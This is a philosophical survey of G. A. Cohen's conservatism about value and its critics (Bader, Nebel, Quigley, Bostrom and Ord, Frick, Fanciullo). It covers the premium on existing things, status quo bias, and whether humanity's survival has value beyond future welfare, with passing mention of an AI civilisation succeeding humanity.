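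A similar oddity arises in how the conservative should feel about a replacement. If a statue worth 100, plus a premium of 10 for existing, is to be replaced by one worth 105, he expects beforehand to lose 110 and gain 105, so he should dread the change. Afterwards, the new statue has its own premium, so he has lost 110 and gained 115, and it seems that he should be pleased. Bader traces the problem to Cohen's treating the premium as extra value that a thing has because it exists. He argues that adding value to valuable things does not explain why the things themselves matter. He would prefer to say that existing things have a status we must respect.

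On that reading the three statues are less puzzling. Suppose a council wrongly demolishes a good old library and builds a slightly better one. That wrong would not justify knocking down the new library to build a third, because the new building has a claim of its own, whatever its origins. However, Bader finds that Cohen meant the premium as value and wanted his view to be compatible with consequentialism. Cohen also thought that we may have to act to preserve a thing, not merely refrain from destroying it. A version of his view that replaced the premium with respect would have to keep that feature to apply to the gentle extinction, where humanity ends because people do not act.

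According to Bader, Cohen does not address how his view applies to bad things. If existing good things get a premium, symmetry suggests that existing bad things should get a penalty. Suppose a slum is worth −100 and the penalty is 10, so the slum counts for −110. Replacing it with a worse slum, worth −105, then looks like an improvement. Once the worse slum exists, it counts for −115, so replacing it with one worth −110 looks like an improvement too. A city could make itself steadily more miserable this way. Cohen could deny the symmetry. The existence of a good thing may give us reason to look after it, but the existence of a bad thing gives us reason only to want it gone, not to want something worse in its place.

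How the premium varies with value also matters. If every valuable thing gets the same premium of 10, then ten sketches worth 9 each count for 190, while a masterpiece worth 100 counts for only 110. A conservative who can rescue either the sketches or the masterpiece should therefore save the sketches. With a flat premium, the total depends heavily on how many things are counted. Anyone who wanted to weigh humanity in this way would have to decide whether it was one very valuable thing or billions of things, and this method provides no way to decide.

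Bader's interpretation has an even stranger consequence if the replacement is inevitable. If one thing will give way to another whatever we do, then both count as existing, both have a premium, and a loss of particular value gives no ground for regret. So if people became convinced that an AI civilisation would inevitably succeed them, they would lose this reason to be sorry about it. That is hard to believe. The death of a language is sad even when nobody could have saved it, and it is no less sad because another language was always going to take its place.

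### Whether history explains the cases

So far, the old statue and the new one have differed only in how good they are, but in real cases the old thing usually has a history too. Pugh and colleagues try to separate these two factors with a pair of imagined cases. In one, Michelangelo has carved *David* from a unique material and later realises that he could use the same material to make an even more beautiful statue of Eve. He is certain to succeed, but he would have to destroy *David*. Cohen's view implies that he should not do it, and Pugh and colleagues think this implication has great intuitive force.

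In the other case there is enough material for both, and Michelangelo makes *Eve* as well. Right afterwards he has an idea for something better still, but making it would mean destroying *Eve*. This replacement seems much easier to accept, yet the premium for existing should apply to *Eve* as it does to *David*. The obvious difference is that people have admired *David* for a very long time, whereas *Eve* is new. Pugh and colleagues conclude that our reluctance to replace *David* comes mainly from its history and its place in human art, which they count as a form of personal value.

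The comparison is imperfect because sculptors are free to scrap their own recent work, and we may be deferring to Michelangelo. But even if *Eve* already belonged to a city whose people had not yet seen it, destroying it for a better statue would be much less troubling than destroying *David*. Any remaining reluctance would support Cohen's view, but it is much weaker than the reluctance his argument began with.

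Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, sets out how a consequentialist can use the same point to explain the cases without any special reason to keep what exists. If historical significance is a source of final value, as it may be for Diana's dress, many of Cohen's examples are not exchanges of one thing for something better. Suppose *David* is worth 100 for its beauty and 20 for its history, and *Eve* would be worth 105. Destroying *David* to make *Eve* would lose 15 units of value, so a maximiser would refuse.

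The reply works for *David*, and for All Souls, because a reformed institution could not acquire its past by doing better research. It probably works for the Tintoretto. If rarity can also confer final value, which is disputed, the reply also covers unusual objects that have no particular history. But a consequentialist of this kind still disagrees with Cohen, because a valuable enough replacement can always outweigh the extra value. If *Eve* is worth 125, the maximiser melts down *David*. A conservative who also counts *David*'s history, and adds the premium of 10, would do so only if *Eve* were worth more than 130.

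The reply does not cover cases in which history cannot make the difference. The new *Eve* is one, if we feel any reluctance about it. The death of a friend is another, since a stranger has reason to be sorry about it without having to think that the friend was historically significant. To isolate Cohen's idea, we would need an existing thing and a possible replacement whose histories were equally valuable. O'Brien (2022), in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, argues that our judgements about Cohen's own cases do not support his view over more standard accounts of value, but that a case of "Mirrored Histories" does, at least for someone who shares Cohen's conservative attitude. A person without that attitude may see no reason in such a case to prefer what already exists.

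Sass also concedes to Cohen that it may be intuitive that we have stronger reason to preserve historically significant things than to promote the same value elsewhere. For example, a city might have to choose between repairing an ancient temple and spending the same money on a monument that is certain to become just as significant in time. A maximiser would rank the two projects equally, but many people would still repair the temple. If they are right, the reason to preserve the temple is stronger than the amount of value at stake would suggest. Consequentialists who think the strength of a reason depends on the amount of value cannot accept this conclusion.

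Sass offers the conservative two ways to explain the extra strength. The first is that we owe a cultural and historical heritage *recognition respect*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for giving something the weight it is due when we decide how to act. The second is that a virtuous person cultivates the right kind of connection with that heritage. Neither explanation requires the heritage to be one's own. Sass observes that people would widely regard the destruction of the Pyramids as a tragedy, although the civilisation that built them is long gone. He adds that we might have stronger reason to preserve a burial site when the culture that holds it sacred still exists.

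This gives Cohen less than he wanted, because it protects only things with a significant past. It doesn't protect the new *Eve*, or the picture in the cellar if its history is unremarkable. The restriction hardly matters for humanity, whose past is as significant as anything we know of. If that past has final value, an AI of equal value must make up for lacking it, perhaps by being happier or wiser than humanity would have been. A maximiser who accepts Sass's reply will then count the past, find the totals equal and be indifferent again. Someone who also accepts the concession will not be indifferent, because the reason to preserve what has that past is stronger than the reason to bring about the same amount of value in another form.

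## Justifying the preference for what exists

A painting's history may explain why most people would refuse to swap it for a slightly better one. Cohen thought there was also a reason to keep valuable things whose history is unremarkable, but he said little about where that reason comes from. Nebel compares three possible sources, each of which leads to a different version of conservatism about value.

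- *Existential conservatism*, which he attributes to Cohen: if an existing thing has final value, we have reason to preserve it.
- *Attitudinal conservatism*, which he attributes to Samuel Scheffler: if we value something that is worth valuing, we have reason to preserve it.
- *Object-affecting conservatism*, which is his own proposal: if a thing is worth caring about for its own sake, we have reason to preserve it when, and because, its preservation is good for it.

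On every version, the reason remains even when something at least as good could take the thing's place.

### Because it is valuable

Nebel agrees with Cohen that we should care about a valuable thing, not only its value. But caring in this way does not make someone a conservative. Quigley borrows Scheffler's example of Jill, a painter who wants to make new pictures and does not care how much art the world contains. Quigley adds that she might destroy one of her own pictures to make another that she knows will be worse. Jill cares about pictures rather than the value in them, yet she does not want to keep the ones that exist.

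Existential conservatism also gives us reasons to preserve too many things. If a sandcastle has final value, we have a reason to make it last forever. A defender could say that a permanent sandcastle would be worth less, because part of a sandcastle's charm is that the tide will take it. Nebel answers that someone who lets the castle go for this reason cares mainly about its value, which is the attitude Cohen objected to. Cohen said that it is in the nature of bonfires and shooting stars to disappear. This is a better reply, since a person who cares about a bonfire for itself may want it to burn out as bonfires do. But frescoes also fade if nobody looks after them, so Cohen would need a way to tell which endings belong to a thing's nature.

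Sensory pleasure, which has final value but is replaceable, is a clearer counterexample. Nebel sets aside pleasures that respond to something valuable, such as parents' delight in a child's success. Parents should not want to exchange that delight for a greater delight in a good dinner.

Existential conservatism also has difficulty with things that no longer exist. The second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* is lost. Nebel imagines that scholars find a second book that is actually a fake by the medieval philosopher Averroes. He thinks we would have reason to destroy the fake if we could get Aristotle's book in return. He also imagines that All Souls admits undergraduates, hosts children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock record label. If the college could undo all this immediately, Cohen would surely want it to. But existential conservatism gives a reason to keep the record label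 and no reason to bring back the old college.

Quigley agrees about restoration but thinks these examples prove too little. The record label is probably worth much less than the old college, so a modest bias towards the label would be outweighed anyway. To test the principle, we have to suppose the new college is slightly better than the old one. The new college now has the premium for existing, so restoring the old one would be a mistake. Anyone who sided with Cohen against the original reform will find this hard to accept. According to Quigley, Cohen accepted it but regarded it as a shortcoming of his view.

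### Because we value it

On Nebel's account, Scheffler starts from what it is to value something. A person who values an old church sees herself as having reasons to treat it in certain ways, including a reason to preserve it. If the church is worth valuing, she is right about those reasons. Valuing also involves attachment, which requires acquaintance, and nobody can be acquainted with something that does not exist yet. Even if she is sure that she would love a new church just as much, she cannot value it now, so only the old one gives her this kind of reason.

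This deals well with the cases that trouble Cohen. People who value a sandcastle value it partly as something that will not last. People don't become attached to particular sensations, though they may be attached to a *kind* of pleasure. Nebel suggests that if people lost the capacity for sexual pleasure and gained a greater capacity for intellectual pleasure, there would be something to regret besides any loss of value. The fellows of the transformed All Souls would still be attached to the old college and not yet to the record label. After thirty years, their attachment and their reasons might both have shifted to the label, which seems right.

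The problem is that we would then have reason to preserve only what we are attached to. Nebel does not value opera or Slavic literature, but he thinks it would be wrong to let either disappear if he could easily prevent it. This might be because the loss would harm people who do value them. To rule this out, he supposes that you lose something you value but come to value its replacement even more, so that you end up very slightly better off. He thinks he should still prevent the loss if he easily can. This case is less convincing than his others, because if the exchange benefits you, it seems that a bystander ought to ask you before interfering.

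Nebel's case of unvisited wilderness is more important. Nobody is acquainted with a forest that no one has ever reached, or with a planet too far away to observe. Nebel holds that we still have reason to preserve them, even if destroying them would make way for more beautiful ones. Quigley doubts that a theory of conservatism has to explain this. Cohen claimed that everyone sane has the conservative disposition to some degree, and concern for remote planets is far from universal. Quigley observes that most people who have the disposition happily eat factory-farmed pigs, which have a far better claim to moral concern than a planet does.

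Quigley also makes a stronger reply, that the intuition may not support conservatism. It may well be wrong to destroy a beautiful planet and leave nothing, but a conservative has to say that it would be wrong to destroy it even for the sake of a slightly more beautiful one. Quigley mentions Michael Otsuka's asteroid example, which might show that remote and beautiful things merit preservation, but no more than they merit creation. If so, the wilderness case is not evidence for conservatism and does not count against Scheffler.

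Scheffler's requirement of acquaintance is harder to defend. Once the old All Souls has gone, we are no longer acquainted with it. If we value only our memory of it, it is unclear why we should restore the college. And if a memory can give us reason to restore something, Nebel asks why a thought about the future can't give us an equal reason to create something.

Quigley thinks it sometimes can. He replaces acquaintance with *familiarity*, which comes in degrees and can outlast its object. A man may still know his childhood home intimately after a developer has torn it down. In rare cases people can even be familiar with something that has never existed, such as a house they have spent years designing in detail. Quigley thinks it would be disrespectful to give them a different, slightly better house, even if they would come to prefer it. On this view the bias is towards what is familiar,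 and it favours existing things because those are usually the ones we know best.

This explains why people are biased, but they might still do better to train themselves out of it. Quigley justifies the bias by Cohen's idea of accepting the given. Someone who was always ready to trade in their home, work and spouse for better ones would probably be unhappy, even if every trade succeeded. A moderate bias protects people from this. Quigley suggests modelling it as a multiplier. A moderate conservative treats a familiar thing as 1.2 times as valuable as it is, and so would give up a house worth 100 only for one worth more than 120. A multiplier of 3 would be indefensible. He recognises that someone who keeps calculating like this has already lost some of the contentment the bias is meant to protect. He therefore offers another model in which the bias raises the amount of harm we tolerate before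 we consider alternatives at all.

Quigley's account is the most psychologically believable of the three, but it gives up what was distinctive about Cohen's. The pain of a broken attachment and the contentment of a settled life are both consequences, so a maximiser can count them. Quigley himself says that his conservatism does not ultimately conflict with maximising value. His account gives no reason to regret the loss of the unknown Tintoretto in the sealed cellar, because nobody was familiar with it.

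### Because its survival is good for it

Nebel's own version depends on distinguishing two meanings of "value". A person has *status-value*, which means she is worth caring about for her own sake. Status-value is not a quantity, and nobody has to produce more of it. She also has a *good*, because her life can go better or worse for her. If something has status-value, we have reason to want things to go well for it. The Nazi Party had a good, since some events helped it and others harmed it, but it was not worth caring about, so nobody had a reason to preserve it.

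These ideas explain why we should keep a person alive, but not why we should refuse a better replacement. To explain the refusal, Nebel needs the premise that it is never better for someone to come into existence than never to exist. The usual argument for this premise is that if a person had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse.

Suppose a woman has thirty good years ahead of her, worth 30 units to her, and someone could replace her with a new person whose whole life would be worth 35. If we add up the value, the replacement is a gain of 5. On Nebel's view, the woman loses 30 and the new person gains nothing, because existing is not better for him than never having existed. There is therefore a reason to keep her and, as far as the good of each person is concerned, no reason to replace her.

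The premise is compatible with death being harmful, even though death also replaces existence with non-existence. An early death leaves the woman with a shorter life instead of a longer one, and both lives would have been hers. Nebel thinks the same can be true of a friendship, which is better if it lasts longer, although it isn't in a bad state after it ends.

Some philosophers reject the premise, including Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz, whom Nebel cites. Even if the premise is true, it may not establish as much as Nebel needs. A happy life could be good for the person who has it without being better for him than never existing, and someone might think this is reason enough to create him. The new person's 35 units would then have to be weighed after all.

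Nebel's view can also seem too strong. For Cohen, a good enough replacement outweighs the premium on what already exists. But Nebel's premise implies that the new person would gain nothing by existing even if his life were worth 3,000 instead of 35. Any reason to accept the exchange would have to come from something else, perhaps what he would do for others. This is the right result for people, though it is probably too strict when applied to statues.

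It is also unclear whether a statue has a good at all. Nebel thinks that chipping a sculpture is bad for it and that grinding it to powder is worse. This may sound less strange given that water and sunlight are good for a plant. But perhaps "bad for the sculpture" only means that the sculpture becomes less valuable, in which case caring about what is bad for it is just caring about its value. The Venus de Milo might be a case in which the two differ. New arms might make it more beautiful, but one could perhaps say that they would still be bad for it, because they would make it less the work that it is. Nebel does not insist that artworks have a good. If only sentient beings do, his argument applies to people and animals but not to paintings and colleges, and any justification for preserving those would have to come from another principle.

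If we allow Nebel the wider view, his account handles most of the test cases well. Scrubbing off a pavement drawing before the artist meant it to fade is bad for the drawing, but lasting for ever would not be good for it. Pleasure lacks status-value, since we care about it for the sake of whoever feels it. Bulldozing an unvisited forest is bad for the forest, whether or not anyone is attached to it. Restoration remains difficult. Nebel says that both the original and its replacement may have a claim, and that the answer will depend on the case. Quigley points out that the original has already suffered its harm, whereas the replacement could still lose everything. If the two are equally worth caring about, Nebel's principle seems to favour the replacement, as Cohen's does.

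### The same thing, earlier or later

The Mirrored Histories case from O'Brien's *Conservatism Reconsidered* offers a further defence of existential conservatism. As Quigley describes it, in one history a valuable thing exists throughout the past and then ceases to exist at a certain moment. In the other, the very same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. It exists for equally long in both, but it is destroyed only in the first. If we have reason to prefer the second, this supports Cohen.

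The case is well designed because it excludes most other explanations. Neither history involves a replacement, so neither gains from a better successor. We can suppose that the person choosing will live alongside the thing for their whole life in either history, so their attachment favours neither. Object-affecting conservatism also seems to give no reason to prefer one history, since the thing has an equally long and equally good existence in both, though Quigley allows that it might supply one.

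The remaining preference is rather faint. Quigley grants that O'Brien has isolated a purely existential intuition, but doubts that it could explain a disposition as strong and widespread as the one Cohen described. We would not think someone insane for saying that only the length of the thing's existence mattered. The preference may also come from our tendency to like stories that improve, since one history gets better as it goes on and the other gets worse. A maximiser could count improvement as a good feature of a history without caring about the particular thing in it.

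### The charge of bias

In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its drink with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind taste tests. Customers were furious, and the company brought the old drink back. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) attributes the new drink's failure to status quo bias, a tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it is the present one. If this bias is common, it may be the real source of our sympathy with Cohen.

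There is good evidence that status quo bias is common. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) describe an experiment in which researchers gave students either a decorated mug or a large chocolate bar for filling in a questionnaire, then offered everyone the chance to swap. Because the researchers assigned the rewards at random, about half the students should have received the one they liked less, but about 90 per cent kept what they had.

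Another study asked two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other, to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Most people in each group preferred the service they already had. Of the customers with the reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper and less reliable service that the other group had. Of the customers with the unreliable supply, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it, and 5.8 per cent chose the reliable one.

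Bostrom and Ord allow that the students may have grown fond of their mugs, which would not be irrational. This doesn't fit well with Quigley's account of attachment, because he thinks familiarity takes time and attention, and the students had only just received the mugs. Some quicker process seems to be involved. Nebel also cites a review by the psychologists Scott Eidelman and Christian Crandall, which found that people tend to regard existing things as good and older things as better.

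The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* uses status quo bias to argue that conservatism is false. The bias would already lead us to do almost exactly what conservatism requires, so we would expect to find Cohen's examples persuasive even if he were wrong. Their persuasiveness is therefore poor evidence that he is right.

This objection is strong against existential conservatism, which has little to support it except our reactions to examples. It is much weaker against object-affecting conservatism, because Nebel's argument for that view rests on claims about what is good for a person and whether existence can benefit her. An experiment with mugs gives us no reason to doubt those claims. The experiments also cannot show that any version of conservatism is false, since people might be biased towards what exists and still have good reason to keep some of it.

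Status quo bias also fails to explain why our considered judgements favour only some existing things. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to make everyone in Britain drive on the right, without accidents, expense or confusion. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left just because it is the current rule. If their sympathy with Cohen came only from this bias, they would want to keep the left-hand rule as they want to keep the Tintoretto. On reflection, they seem to care about existing things only when those things have value of their own.

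Nebel argues that it is also hard to say what would make status quo bias irrational. Many economists think that a preference is irrational only if it is uninformed, inconsistent or arbitrary. But people often show the bias even when they know everything relevant about the alternatives, and preferring something because it exists *now* seems no more arbitrary than preferring something because it is better for *me*. A critic of the bias has to claim that existing is not a good reason to prefer a thing, which Cohen denies in the case of valuable things.

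Bostrom and Ord propose a way to detect the bias without settling this dispute. Their *reversal test* applies when someone thinks that increasing some quantity would have bad consequences overall. We ask whether decreasing it would also be bad. If they say yes, they have to explain why the present level is better than a higher or lower one. If they can't, we should suspect status quo bias, because few of the possible levels are better than those on either side, and it would be a coincidence if the present level were one of them.

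Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence. Most people who think it would be bad to raise everyone's intelligence would also think it bad to lower it. Sometimes such a pair of judgments has a good explanation. Evolution has probably given us hearts of about the right size for our bodies. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and our clothes, vehicles and buildings would no longer fit. Bostrom and Ord do not think any comparable explanation works for intelligence.

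Nebel replies that conservatism supplies an explanation, because a large change in intelligence in either direction would damage existing things of value, such as our present ways of life. He calls this only a partial rescue, since the benefits of greater intelligence might be worth the damage. But the explanation could seem too convenient, because a conservative can give it whatever the present level is.

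A second thought experiment from Bostrom and Ord helps show how strong the case for preferring what exists is. A poison gets into the water and slightly damages everyone's brain. Scientists offset the damage with a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount. Years later, the poison is about to clear, and people will become cleverer than ever. Nobody would add more poison to prevent this. Yet doing nothing will produce the same result as enhancing a population that had never drunk the poison.

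A conservative who opposes enhancement in order to protect our way of life has to explain why the same concern would not justify the poison. He might say that it is worse to poison people than to let something valuable disappear. But Cohen thought that we sometimes have to act to preserve a thing, so the conservative would have to admit that there is some reason to use the poison. The best answer is that this reason is very weak, but then the same concern would also be a weak objection to enhancement.

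None of this applies directly to replacing one statue with another, because the reversal test applies only to quantities that can go up or down, and *David* and *Eve* are not two points on a scale. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlook one way of meeting the burden of proof.

The closest equivalent is to reverse the order in which two equally good statues, *x* and *y*, were made. Since a conservative prefers whichever exists, he may seem to contradict himself, but Nebel avoids this by marking each preference with the thing that exists at the time:

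*x* ≻ₓ *y* and *y* ≻ᵧ *x*.

The conservative is consistent because he never holds both preferences at once. But the electricity customers were consistent in the same way, and they may still have been biased. To show that he isn't biased, the conservative needs an independent reason to favour what already exists.

Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, suggests that the bias may contain some wisdom, because an inclination so deep in human thinking probably has lasting adaptive value. Even if a reluctance to change kept our ancestors alive, that would not be enough to justify the conservative's preference, because, as Bostrom and Ord point out, cruelty and cheating might have been adaptive too.

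### One loss or a lasting one

*Against Conservatism About Value* also presents a dilemma that does not depend on psychology. If replacing a valuable thing is bad, the badness may occur once, at the moment of replacement, or continue for as long as the original would have lasted. The post argues that neither option is acceptable.

Suppose first that the loss counts once, for 1,000 units, and that you could replace your child with another who would be happier by 1,500 units. The replacement would be a net gain of 500 units, yet a conservative would surely oppose it. A reader of the post replied that conservatives should be moderates, who accept a replacement when the gain is large enough. This view is consistent with what Cohen said. A conservative can also count the loss of a child much more heavily than the loss of a statue, and add that the child has a right not to be killed.

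A worse problem with a single fixed penalty is that it allows long-lasting things to be replaced for small gains, which conservatism was supposed to forbid. Suppose a statue contributes 100 units of value a year and a possible replacement would contribute 101. If the penalty is 1,000, the replacement makes up for it after a thousand years. A gain of one per cent is therefore enough to justify melting down the original, provided that the new statue will last longer than that.

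Another suggestion from the comments avoids this result by making the penalty a fixed proportion of what the lost thing would have gone on to contribute. If the original would have lasted another 2,000 years, it would have contributed 200,000 units, and a penalty of 10 per cent is 20,000. The new statue would contribute only 2,000 more than the original over the same period, so the conservative refuses. It would have to contribute more than 110 a year to be worth the exchange, however long both statues would last. This works because the penalty grows with the time the original had left. The total is the same whether we subtract 20,000 at once or 10 a year for 2,000 years.

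The post's objection to a lasting penalty uses a long series of replacements. Someone could live for ever. Instead she dies after a century and a slightly happier person replaces her, and the same thing happens every century after that. Suppose that the first person's happiness is worth 100 a year, each successor's is worth 1 more than the last, and each replacement carries a penalty of 10 a year for ever. After *n* replacements, each year counts for

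100 + *n* − 10*n* = 100 − 9*n*.

After twelve replacements, the person alive is happier than anyone before her, at 112, but the year counts for −8. Each further replacement lowers the total, even though people keep getting happier. Eventually they live in something like a utopia, which the conservative has to rank below a world with one moderately happy immortal.

A reader objected that the example ignores how long people live. The woman whose life is worth 112 a year lives for a hundred years, which comes to 11,200. The immortal would pass that total after 112 years and keep going, so a world in which everyone loses an endless life is not obviously a utopia. This seems a good answer about people, but it does not help with statues. If a city replaced its statue every century, then after a hundred replacements it would have one worth 200, and each year would count for −800. That is absurd,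 because all the city has done is keep improving its statue.

The figure is so extreme partly because the penalties never end, whereas real statues eventually crumble. If each statue would have lasted only another 500 years, no more than five penalties would apply at once, and they would subtract at most 50 a year. The yearly figure would then rise above its starting point of 100 after a little more than 5,000 years. This is less absurd, but it still implies that the city is worse off for most of that time than when it began, even though it has a better statue.

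The best reply is that ignoring a reason to keep something does not in itself make the world worse. Each generation could have a reason to keep its statue, because that statue exists and is worth cherishing. It would not follow that a history in which every generation ignored this reason was worse than one in which none did. The dilemma is about when the badness occurs, but on this view there need be none beyond the loss of the statue's own value.

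In his paper on status quo bias, Nebel argues that an outcome may be better in one respect because people in it did what they had reason to do. If so, each wrongful replacement might carry a one-time penalty after all, for the wrong decision. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 units. A new statue that is better by 1 unit a year gains only 100 in its century, so a generation that looks no further ahead should refuse it. But if every generation replaced the statue anyway, the improvements would build on one another, and after twenty centuries they would outweigh all the penalties. The city would then have been right to refuse each replacement on its own, but could still be glad that it had made them all.

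## From valuable things to humanity

Because its members die, humanity lasts only if people go on having children, whereas a city can keep a statue by leaving it where it stands. So anyone with a reason to keep humanity also has a reason to bring new people into existence. Cohen's conservatism does not obviously provide a reason to do so, since it favours what exists over what might exist in its place.

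### Frick's argument

Frick tries to derive such a reason from the value of humanity itself. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Humanity has final value.
2. The fitting response to a thing's final value includes being disposed to sustain it.
3. Humanity will last only if each generation makes sure that another follows.
4. So each generation has a pro tanto reason to make sure that another follows.

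Frick supports the first premise by comparing humanity to natural wonders, works of art and cultures, and by pointing to its capacities for reason, morality and art. A critic could reply that these capacities belong to individual people, and that valuable things do not always form a valuable group, just as ten fine paintings stored in a warehouse do not together make another work of art. But it took many generations, each building on the work of the last, to create mathematics and the English language. If such achievements help to make humanity valuable, at least some of that value belongs to humanity as a whole.

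One objection to the second premise is that we may value a sandcastle without wanting it to last, and perhaps humanity should also end when its time comes. An observation by the philosopher James Lenman helps Frick answer this objection, although Lenman made it for the opposite purpose. In *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), Lenman argues that whether we are living in humanity's youth or its old age depends only on how much longer humanity happens to last. He concludes that a species cannot die young as a person can. But if humanity has no natural span, it cannot exceed one either, so nobody can say that ending soon is part of what makes it valuable.

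The conclusion is about generations, not individual couples. One couple's decision to have no children makes almost no difference to humanity's survival while there are billions of people, though it might make a great deal of difference if only two hundred were left.

Frick contrasts his argument with a more familiar one, that we should ensure humanity's survival because we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives ever lived. Hilary Greaves shows how powerful that argument can be. She takes 10¹⁶ as a fairly conservative estimate of how many people the future will hold if we avoid early extinction. On that estimate, raising the chance of imminent extinction by 0.00001 per cent would mean a billion fewer lives on average, about a tenth of the population expected this century.

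The two arguments have different implications for population size. If happy lives are what matter, twenty billion happy people are better than ten billion, and it makes no difference whether they live together or one after another. Frick's argument gives no reason to have more people at any time than humanity needs in order to last and do well.

Frick's argument should also appeal to people who doubt that a child's future happiness is a moral reason to have the child. This doubt rests on the thought that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse, which the philosopher John Broome calls the intuition of neutrality. Someone who accepts this intuition cannot object to extinction on the ground that it prevents happy lives, but can still accept Frick's argument.

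Broome himself thinks that the intuition leads to trouble, because neutrality is "greedy". Suppose that one person exists and has a life worth 5. Adding a second person with a life worth 1 is neutral, so the result is no worse than before. Now suppose instead that the first person's life is worth 4 and the second person's is worth 3. This outcome is better than the one with lives worth 5 and 1, since it contains more welfare and shares it more equally, so it is also no worse than the original outcome. Yet the only person who existed at the start is worse off, so the supposedly neutral addition has offset that person's loss.

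One response is to treat the intuition as a claim about what we have reason to do, not about which outcomes are better. We have reason not to harm the first person, and no reason to create the second for that person's own sake. This fits Frick's argument, which also concerns how we should respond to something valuable. But his argument does not depend on it, and someone who thinks happy lives improve the world can accept both reasons for having a next generation.

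### More rhinos and earlier jazz

Lenman doubts that the value of a species gives us a reason to prolong it. If it is good that there are rhinos, he asks, why isn't it better to have more of them at once? Most people who want to save the rhino do not think it would be better, provided there are enough for the species to be secure. If more rhinos at one time would not be better, it is unclear why more rhinos over time would be. Similarly, if it is better for jazz to exist at more times, we ought to regret that there was none in the sixteenth century, and nobody does.

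Frick answers that these questions assume that the way to respond to value is to promote it, by bringing about as much of it as possible. Cherishing is a different way of responding to value. A person who cherishes jazz has reason to teach it and to keep the clubs open, but no reason to wish that the Elizabethans had played it, because in the sixteenth century there was no jazz to cherish.

This explains why we do not regret the late arrival of jazz, but it may not seem to explain why jazz should last longer. A lover of jazz who does not want it to exist at as many times as possible can still want another century of it, probably because at each moment she wants it not to end. Similarly, you would be glad of ten more years with a friend without wishing that she had been born ten years earlier.

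Frick's reason therefore arises only once there is something to sustain. A visitor to Earth who could have created human beings before any existed would have had no such reason to do so. This makes Frick a kind of conservative, and he needs to answer the charge that our preference for what exists is only status quo bias. His comparison with art and cultures is unlikely to persuade someone who already suspects that bias in those cases.

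Another of Lenman's arguments concerns people instead of humanity. The last generation will suffer a misfortune, because nobody will carry on its projects. But since humanity cannot last forever, some generation must suffer this misfortune, and from an impersonal standpoint it makes no very obvious difference which. Lenman may be right about this misfortune, but that doesn't undermine Frick's argument, since humanity could lose a great deal by ending early even if the last generation were equally unhappy whenever it lived.

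### How much humanity would be worth

In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) challenges Frick to say how much weight this extra value has, a question Cohen declined to answer about statues. He puts the same question to Scheffler, and to Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard, who think extinction would wrong past people who made sacrifices for posterity. All four hold that humanity's continued existence matters for some reason besides the welfare of future people. Fanciullo thinks we should prefer the simpler view that only future people's welfare counts.

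To illustrate Fanciullo's argument with numbers, suppose there will be 1,000 future people, and each life is either good (barely worth living, +1) or bad (barely not worth living, −1). If all the lives are good, humanity's survival is better than a gentle extinction. If they are all bad, Fanciullo expects Frick to agree that extinction is better. Now start with 1,000 good lives and make them bad one at a time. When there are 500 of each, total welfare is zero. After one more change, there are 499 good lives and 501 bad ones, and the total is −2. Is survival still better than extinction at that point?

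If survival is no longer better, humanity's extra value is at most 2, which is only the difference between a slightly good life and a slightly bad one. That is far less than anyone who speaks of the value of humanity has in mind. But if survival is still better, there must be a later point at which the bad lives outweigh humanity's value. If humanity is worth 100, that point comes at 550 bad lives, and if it is worth 300, at 650. Fanciullo sees no principled way of choosing between these figures.

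A defender might say that survival and extinction are only *imprecisely* equal over part of this range. Derek Parfit, who introduced the idea, suggested that neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, but that they were not exactly equal either, since one more paper by Einstein would not have put him ahead. Fanciullo replies that the range of imprecise equality must also end somewhere. The only place that doesn't look arbitrary is the last step, where the final good life disappears. But it is hard to believe that a single life barely worth living, among countless bad ones, could make so much difference.

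Fanciullo does not claim to have shown that humanity lacks this extra value. The value may have a definite weight that we cannot discover. But he thinks our inability to discover it should make us suspicious, especially when the rival view gives a clear answer in every case.

However, the objection proves too much. Nobody can say exactly how much pain would be too much to accept for the sake of saving Venice, yet few people conclude that Venice matters only for the pleasure it gives. The rival view is also less clear than it seems, because the example takes for granted which lives are worth living. Fanciullo's question about weight arises again when we try to decide this for a single life. If a woman has a happy marriage, work she loves and constant pain, there is no principled way to say how much worse the pain would have to get before her life was not worth living.

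### Keeping something whose parts die

Scheffler also connects conservatism with concern for the future. He acknowledged in the University of Oxford's *2015 Uehiro Lectures* that this connection may seem "surprising or even paradoxical". The difficulty is that conservatism about people and conservatism about humanity can favour different things. Pugh and colleagues imagine a family whose old dog, Jessie, is slow and arthritic. A friend offers them a livelier puppy, but they would fail to value Jessie if they put her down and took the puppy. Pugh and colleagues suggest that the same thought favours extending the lives of existing people over replacing them with a new generation.

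Suppose medicine could keep everyone now alive healthy for ever, but the planet would then have no room for children. A conservative about people would have reason to choose this over another generation. A conservative about humanity would not have to object, because humanity would still exist without births or deaths, and she has reason to want births only because people die.

Finneron-Burns illustrates that reason by comparing humanity with a forest. A forester who wants to keep an oak wood has to plant acorns, even if she doesn't care how many oaks there are in the world. Her reason for planting comes from the wood that already exists. Similarly, a reason to keep humanity could be a reason to have children without being a reason to increase the number of people. The comparison works only if humanity is itself an existing thing, as it is on Ghiselin and Hull's view of species.

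The comparison also has an uncomfortable side, because a forester may fell a sick tree for the sake of the woodland, but people may not be used this way for the sake of humanity. The reason to keep humanity is acceptable only if it is limited by the claims of the people who would make up humanity, including a claim not to be brought into a miserable life for the sake of the whole.

Existential conservatism extends most easily to humanity. If humanity exists and has final value, there is reason to preserve it, and having children is a way to do so. But this version had little support beyond our reactions to examples, and we can hardly be neutral when the example is humanity.

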